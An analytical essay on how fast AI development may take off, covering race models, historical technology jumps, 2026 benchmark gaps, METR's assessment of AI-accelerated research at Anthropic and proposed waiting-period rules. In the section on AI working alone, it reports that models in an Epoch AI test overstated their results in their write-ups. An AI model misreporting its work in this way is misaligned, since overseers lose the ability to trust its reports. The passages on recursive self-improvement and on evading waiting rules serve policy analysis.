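Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, return to a single choice between speed and safety. They agree with Gan that more competitors make development faster and more dangerous. In their model, this happens because new firms divide a fixed pool of resources into smaller parts and spend more of it on speed, whereas in Gan's model new firms bring more compute with them.

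They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects that achieving AGI would do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can escape this situation because each can see the other stop and respond by stopping too, whereas firms that choose only once can't reward a rival for holding back.

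In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on danger depends on the size of the market. Below the critical size, firms spend enough of the extra money on safety to make AGI less dangerous, while above it the extra funding makes AGI more dangerous. If only a few firms were competing, policies that restrict compute could therefore lengthen takeoff and still increase the risk when AGI arrives.

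The models disagree most clearly about whether rivals slow down when one company does. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly should cause its competitors to slow down too, possibly leaving everyone better off. Gan finds a limited response, and none to small changes. The size of the prize probably explains much of the difference. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume an enormous reward for being first, and Gan's condition implies that rivals slow down when the prize is large enough compared with what the losers keep. If coming second is still profitable, as it is in most software markets, rivals have less reason to follow a cautious leader. The same paper also finds that a cautious public project could make private firms more careful.

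In several of these models, delay is useful because safety improves with time. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up each month, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* the safe limit keeps rising. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the chance that AGI is aligned rises the longer two rivals wait, although neither can choose how much to invest in safety. Armstrong's teams and Bueno de Mesquita's firms instead give up speed directly for safety, and in *Racing to Ruin* the only safe choice is to stop. If developers learned little about safety by waiting, as Amodei thinks was true in 2023, the case for a much longer takeoff would lose most of the support it gets from Gan's numbers.

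### Whether developers should know more about each other

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that it helps. The difference comes from what developers can do with the knowledge. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use it only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to hold back when their rivals do, and to make speeding up in secret less profitable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track progress inside the companies, so that rivals learn about a new model before its release.

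Even then, faster news can do harm if trust is low. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that suspect their rival might not stop under any circumstances. Both race until disaster if they are nearly certain of this, and both stop if they trust each other enough. At levels of trust in between, they may manage to stop together on an agreed date, but each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Faster news strengthens that temptation because the proof would arrive sooner.

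In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. A joint stop is still possible if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, because waiting for proof is then too dangerous. It is not possible if the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units. Below about 0.6 units it becomes possible again, because a firm can risk stopping first and letting its rival follow.

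## Whether one developer can pull far ahead of the rest

A developer could pull far ahead of its rivals by making one discovery worth years of ordinary progress, or by consistently improving faster than they do. The history of other technologies gives some idea of how often such discoveries happen, and the test scores of current AI models show how far apart developers are now.

### Jumps in past technologies

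AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives. AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800. At the earlier rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, but they took 5, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

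Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of these jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 |
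| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | About 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
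| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve in 38 is too high a share to apply to technology in general, because AI Impacts mostly picked cases that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an online post based on a separate search, counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that about 4, or 8 percent, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. The post suggests that even 8 percent may be too high. Still, Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had expected. On average, they accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

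Several of the jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aircraft was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. By 1919 aircraft could cross the Atlantic and were about four times as fast as the ships. Missiles also had to cross a threshold, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight must be extremely fast to reach another continent. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

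AI research could have a threshold like this. An agent that keeps getting better at research might add little while a person has to check every step, but a lot once it can run a whole project alone. Developers could watch for this threshold in advance, as rocket engineers could have done, but outsiders would find it harder.

The study also gives some support to Christiano's view that progress is smoother when many people are trying to improve the thing that matters. Sixteen trends measured features of products, such as the size of ships, and had two large jumps each on average. Six measured how well a product did its main job, and none of them had a large jump. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years. However, six trends are very few, and nuclear weapons brought a large jump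 in explosive power, which the people who built them certainly cared about.

The study included two AI trends, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, and neither had a jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. But AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition program that helped start the current boom in neural networks, was a few years ahead of the earlier trend, and that would be an enormous lead for an AI company today. The study's ten-year minimum is therefore too high to rule out the jumps that matter most for takeoff.

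A jump also may not leave one developer in front. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957, and the United States first launched its own that year. Several teams were preparing to fly the Atlantic when one of them succeeded. After physicists found the first of the new ceramic superconductors in 1986, others quickly found related materials, and the record temperature for superconductivity rose from about 30 kelvin to about 125 by 1988. Nuclear weapons were different, since the Americans spent about $23 billion in today's money on a secret project and then had the only atomic bombs for four years. A discovery gives a long lead mainly when rivals can't learn about it or can't afford to copy it.

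### How close the leaders were in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models independently, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. The table shows the best score for each of the three leading companies.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| February | 53 | 51 | 57 |
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
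| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| 18 November | 65 | 62 | 61 |

Only scores from the same version of the index are comparable. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka warns that a change in score between versions may come from the tests instead of the models. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 in February and 30 in September, when the tests were harder.

The lead changed at least four times. OpenAI was first in January, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, and Google overtook it in February. Anthropic was first by July and still led on 27 October. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google had overtaken Anthropic. Anthropic regained the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between first and third was 2 points in January, 8 on 27 October and 4 on 18 November, when Artificial Analysis' *Google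 continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) appeared.

Google was 4 points behind Anthropic, or perhaps seven weeks at OpenAI's pace. OpenAI gained 5 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released roughly two months apart. Google itself had gained 11 points in the previous seven weeks.

A company can also raise its score by letting the model work longer on each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much. Fable 5.2's lead over Neon was expensive too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, an average task costs $26.54 with Fable, about four times as much as with Neon.

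The order also depends on the test. In October, five companies each had a model that came first on at least one of the nine tests in the index. A month later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design and AI research. They also found Astra poor at software engineering. A developer far ahead of the rest would probably lead on nearly every test, and no company did.

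### How far behind the followers are

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. Most of the strongest ones come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, so the gap between the best open-weight and closed models is also a rough guide to how far China is behind.

| Estimate | Lag behind the best closed models |
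|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall capability, 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, overall capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK government institute, cyber skills, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The latest of these estimates come from *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The UK figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The later figures are larger, but they cover narrower skills, so they don't show that the overall lag has grown.

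Public tests probably make the followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 tests, a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public and 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions or similar ones. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index in October, with 60 percent of the weight on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The firm changed several tests at the same time, so privacy may not explain the whole increase.

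The 12-point gap also depends on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights weren't yet available. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind. Moonshot's own results for an earlier model, Kimi K3, are more favorable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose to publish, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of them.

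By these estimates, the three leading American companies are weeks apart, and the open-weight developers are four to ten months behind. Kokotajlo thought a lead of roughly four months to three years could be decisive during a soft takeoff. The leaders don't have a lead that large over each other, but they may already have one over everyone else.

### How followers catch up and what stops them

Distillation is one of the cheapest ways to catch up. A follower sends a leader's model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The leader has already paid for the expensive experiments that made the answers good. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal.

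Distillation works only on models that the follower can use. Suppose a leader releases a model one month after finishing it, and a follower needs five months to copy it. The follower is then six months behind. If the leader waits seven months to release the model, the follower is a year behind, even though copying still takes five months. Copying alone also can't put the follower ahead, since it has to wait for the leader to release each new model.

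Ideas can also leak through publications and departing staff, sometimes before a model is released. Researchers who change employers also know which approaches failed, which can save a rival months of wasted training runs. Theft can be the quickest route, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model at once. The thief would still need many chips to run it and skilled staff to improve it.

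Compute limits all of these methods. A company that learns about a better training technique can't use it fully without enough chips, and US export controls make chips harder for Chinese developers to get. Money also limits followers, because they have to pay for training runs before they have a product that can compete with the leader's.

Google had plenty of both, and its recovery in autumn 2026 shows how quickly a rich company can catch up. On 3 September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model was tenth on the Artificial Analysis index and that its planned flagship was overdue. Eight weeks later, Google ranked first. A small company that fell equally far behind would probably have had much more trouble recovering.

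### Models that companies keep to themselves

Outsiders can compare only the models they can test. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back or were still doing so. Siegler traces this caution to Anthropic's Mythos models, whose computer security abilities were also useful to attackers. OpenAI announced that it was pausing development of some models while it investigated possible misalignment. Google at first offered Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, so on 28 October it led the index with a model most people couldn't use.

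Companies may have other reasons for restraint. Siegler mentions suspicions that they had run out of compute, wanted to cut spending before going public, or hoped for rules that would keep newcomers out. But a model withheld for any of these reasons can still help the company's own researchers.

Public scores can hide a large lead. Suppose two companies each have a public model that scores 60, and both improve by 2 points a month. The first releases its models one month after finishing them, and the second waits six months. Their best internal models score 62 and 72, so the second company is five months ahead even though the public scores are equal.

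A developer's public models can also make it look much further behind than it is. Google ranked tenth in early September, but training a large model takes months, so it was almost certainly already far along in developing Argon.

September's results are some evidence that no developer had a large hidden lead at the time. OpenAI's August pause apparently affected GPT-6 Astra. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a score of 53 for both GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google probably wouldn't have caught up so soon if OpenAI had been six months ahead during the pause. This doesn't rule out a lead based on models that OpenAI or Anthropic still hasn't released.

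In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a firm earns nothing from an advance until it releases it, so it gives up earnings by hiding it. A real AI company can use a hidden AI system for research straight away, so hiding may be more attractive than it is in their model.

### Whether the market will stay competitive

A frontier model costs a great deal to develop even if few people use it, while serving one more customer costs comparatively little. Economists expect industries with such costs to end up with few sellers. Suppose each company must spend $10 billion a year on development, and customers bring in $36 billion a year in total, after the cost of running the models. Three companies with equal shares would get $12 billion each and cover their development costs, but four would get $9 billion each and lose money. If development costs triple to $30 billion per company while that income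 only doubles to $72 billion, the market can support only two companies.

Investors can cover losses for years, so companies may not leave as soon as this calculation suggests. Artificial Analysis' page for Fable 5.2 charts models from 16 developers, although only three companies had a model that scored above 60 in mid-November.

Some of the richest potential challengers seem less interested in leading. According to Siegler, the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with other companies being ahead at the frontier. Both companies still have teams working on frontier models, but they also own large stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. An investor in two rivals gains little when one takes customers from the other, so these stakes could weaken competition. For now, they also help fund two leading developers instead of one.

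Prices suggest that competition is still strong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges 20 percent less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. The company's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matches the score that GPT-6 Astra reached in September, two months earlier, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. If prices keep falling at that rate, a developer that keeps a model to itself for long gives up most of what the model could have earned.

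A market can be concentrated without one developer pulling far ahead. Two companies could share the whole frontier and stay level for years, and in Gan's model two developers race less hard than three. But with so few companies, one failed training run or one lost investor could leave a single developer in front.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The table lists some developments that would make a breakaway less or more likely. The time limits are rough judgments.

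| What to watch | Suggests that developers will stay close | Suggests that one is breaking away |
|---|---|---|
| First place on private tests | Changes several times a year | One company keeps it for a year and its lead grows |
| Range of the lead | Different companies lead on different tests | One company leads on almost all of them |
| Time from finishing a model to releasing it | A few weeks | Six months or more, and rising |
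| Rivals' response when a withheld model appears | They match it within about three months | They take longer each time |
| Lag of open-weight models on private tests | Stays below a year | Keeps growing beyond a year |

At the end of 2026, the public evidence on the first two points favours the view that developers will stay close. The time between finishing a model and releasing it is harder to judge, because usually only the developer knows when the model was finished. Developers could make this delay much easier to track by publishing the date their staff first used each model for research, which would reveal little about how the model works.

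## Whether AI is speeding up AI research inside the companies

In autumn 2026, one company, Anthropic, showed outsiders when its staff first got each new model. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far about the feedback loop behind the fast scenarios. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

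### How METR reached its estimate

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free AI use for the analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance.

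The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
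| Range under other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. If METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate could fall to 1.1, hardly any acceleration. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. To explain the figure of 1.4, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than other developers do.

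The scores of unreleased models make a real change of pace more likely. The public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic developed Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of newer internal models don't fit that pattern. The jump may still explain part of the result. The online commenter dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well.

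### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration it saw in October 2026. If the overall pace had doubled, the other 20 percent of the increase would have brought it to only 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). With the same 80 percent share, AI would have sped up progress about 1.2 times if the overall pace was 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 times if it was 3 times the old one.

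METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the largest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it can be consistent with research going about twice as fast. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for the researcher's own work and five for a training run. If the researcher works 12 times faster, the project still takes about 5.4 days, so research goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

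There are other reasons not to rely on staff's impressions. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Controlled trials can't easily replace surveys. METR's trials found that AI models from early 2025 slowed software developers down and that newer ones seem to speed them up, but METR (2026) no longer considers the method reliable.

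### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress, other key measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts because, it said, this information could speed up other AI developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Competition therefore limits what the public can learn about takeoff, because a detailed explanation of why research is speeding up would also help rivals speed up.

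Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't see how METR judged the risk of a shortage of compute for experiments. That missing detail is especially important because such a shortage is the main reason in Davidson and Eth's work to expect the feedback loop to fade.

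Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its main software (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026) and that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic estimated in the private version that the speedup was just under twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

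In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In a 10 November filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what current ones had done.

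### A late arrival of reasoning models

Anthropic may also have sped up by adopting reasoning models, which OpenAI had adopted a year earlier. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with a lot of reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and traced it to reasoning models.

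The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's scores. Anthropic's didn't start rising faster until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, so the industry as a whole hasn't sped up fourfold. Nostalgebraist asks why coding agents should explain Anthropic's speedup when nobody had given that explanation for OpenAI's.

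This is a serious alternative, and it is consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's guess about October 2026, though METR based that guess partly on evidence it couldn't publish. If reasoning models caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new rate, whereas if AI is increasingly doing the research, the rate itself should keep increasing.

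### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A second body of evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. A model's perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, and pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Pachocki published the results in November, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

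*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent. The usual relation between compute and loss would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction of the same size needs a larger multiple of compute.

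The factor of seven depends partly on how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that little changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Loss has fallen by an average of a little under 0.05 a year since 2022, and the recent rate is more than three times that.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw explains the bend without assuming that AI sped up research. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. It then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used spare compute for a series of larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If so, OpenAI had a small compute overhang and left a large improvement unused for two years despite heavy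 competition. That would count against the view that companies take up every gain as soon as it is available.

However, OpenAI's models kept getting better during those two years because the company improved its reinforcement learning instead. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a score of 149. At 14 points a year, the 22-point difference is about 19 months of progress. A company that gets stuck on one method can make up for it with another, so its products may improve more steadily than any one of its methods.

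The capability indices didn't show the sharp bend that loss did in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, according to METR researchers, this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. The bend could also be partly a measurement error, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces after GPT-4 and admits that the sample of code is small.

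OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but this is weak evidence that AI caused the speedup. The evidence would be stronger if loss kept falling at the new rate through 2027, when the company should have no stored-up improvements left.

### Better algorithms or more chips

Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to the recent rise in capability than growth in compute had. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of that figure had typically been too high.

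This agrees with METR's finding that faster growth in compute wasn't behind the acceleration. It also makes a software-driven takeoff more plausible, because AI can write a better algorithm much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to discover which algorithms are better, and a company may spend a great deal on experiments before it can train a model cheaply.

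### What AI can do without human researchers

Tests of AI working alone have given much weaker results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

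Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) set a similar test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These failures are consistent with METR's estimate, because METR studied people who use AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Coding agents can save that setup time without producing good ideas. METR also found that AI working alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff saw "signs of life".

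This kind of speedup has a limit. Suppose a team thinks of 100 promising ideas a year and used to have time to test 20. If agents set up all the tests and there is enough compute, the team can test all 100. Progress would rise less than fivefold, since the team was presumably already testing its best ideas. Once the team can test every idea, faster coding wouldn't help much unless AI could also supply good ideas, which the models in Epoch AI's test failed to do.

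Both tests are small, though, and the companies now have better models than the ones tested. A company can also spend far more on its own agents than an outside tester can. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

### Whether customers hold research back

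Selling AI would slow a company's research if customers used most of its chips, but in the developer's accounts that Gan used, serving paying customers took up at most 27 percent of compute spending.

If the developer stopped serving customers, the compute for its own work would therefore grow by at most 37 percent (100 divided by 73). Under Gan's assumption that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, progress would be about 17 percent faster. With compute doubling every six months, the developer could get the same increase in compute by waiting less than three months. Capability research alone might gain more, because some of the 73 percent already used internally goes to safety work and other uses. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR reached a conclusion.

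A developer that turned customers away would also lose money it needs for its next chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in the part of 2026 he covers. Even if serving customers delays research slightly this year, the revenue can pay for much more research next year.

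Developers would need a large research budget even in an ordinary market, if each model lost most of its value within months. The size of the budget therefore doesn't prove that they are racing for a winner-take-all prize. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that steep competition was probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025, but that could mean competition for customers as well as for the prize. Both motives often lead to the same work, such as improving coding agents.

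A chip shortage would make the motives easier to tell apart. A company that mainly wants customers would delay training runs to keep its service going, while one that mainly wants to develop advanced AI first would limit customers' use to keep training.

### How much a doubling says about takeoff

A doubled pace isn't enough for a fast takeoff. A takeoff that would have lasted six years at the old pace would instead last three, which is still soft. To finish in six months, developers would need to go twelve times as fast throughout. Christiano expected roughly a doubling when AI first matched the human contribution to research, before any explosive growth.

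Whether rivals have sped up also matters. If Anthropic were working at twice the old pace and its rivals weren't, it would gain a year on them every year. Public scores in November showed it only slightly ahead. The small lead is some evidence that the acceleration isn't limited to one company, though Anthropic may have used some of the gain to catch up with OpenAI, and it may not have released its best models.

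The time until the next doubling would be much more informative. The table shows three hypothetical continuations of the trend, each starting in October 2026 at twice the old pace.

| Date | The pace doubled only once | The pace doubles every year | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| July 2027 | 2 | 3.4 | 8 |

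The last column follows Christiano's illustration. If that pattern continued, the pace would rise without limit by October 2027. In practice a bottleneck would stop the rise, but nobody outside the companies has good evidence about where.

METR's measurements aren't precise enough to separate these cases early. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure behind its estimate of 2 were 1.3 or 3. With the same relative uncertainty, an estimate of 4 in April 2027 could mean anything from 2.6 to 6, which overlaps with the range for a pace that had stopped rising. An estimate of 8 in July would be clear, but under the fastest pattern only three months would be left. METR's assessment also took eleven weeks, so a clear warning might arrive almost too late to use unless evaluators monitored the companies continuously.

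## Rules that limit the speed of development directly

If the last clear warning of a very fast takeoff could come only three months before the end, people would need to agree on limits in advance. The limits proposed in 2026 differ mainly in what they restrict: the models a company may use for research, the number of chips, how capable the next model may be, or how much danger the company may create.

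### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a possible US law. He still calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. The line is hard to draw because companies have used AI for years in routine parts of model development, such as writing code to filter data.

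Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable frontier model, during which nobody could use that model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

If each model has to wait before it can help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait about 6, and a 90-day wait about 4. Building each model also takes time, so the real maximum is lower.

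| Time to build each generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | No limit | 26 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The wait has the largest effect if AI makes development extremely quick. A 60-day wait cuts the number of generations in a given period by less than half if each takes 90 days to develop, but by more than nine tenths if each takes 5 days. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

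The table exaggerates the delay, however, because the company can still use the previous model for research while it waits. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as people could manage alone, and the new one would make it three times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does what would take people alone 120 days, instead of 180. Once it can use the new model, it needs 20 days to make up the difference. In general, the delay is the length of the wait multiplied by (1 − old speed ÷ new speed). If the new model made research 20 times as fast, the delay would be 54 days.

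Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They conclude that the proposal wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei had asked for in September.

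Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar estimates from the AI Futures Project. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about 2 months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

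A rule that covered only "significantly greater" capabilities would be easier to evade. A company could make ten small improvements, none of them significant compared with the previous model, and never have to wait. It could also start using a model shortly before it declared the training finished. Comparing each model with the best one that has completed its wait would close the first loophole. To close the second, an inspector would need records of which model the researchers used each day, and the wait would have to start from the last change to the model. If the company sold the model during the wait, the rule would have to stop its customers, including rival AI developers, from using it for the same research.

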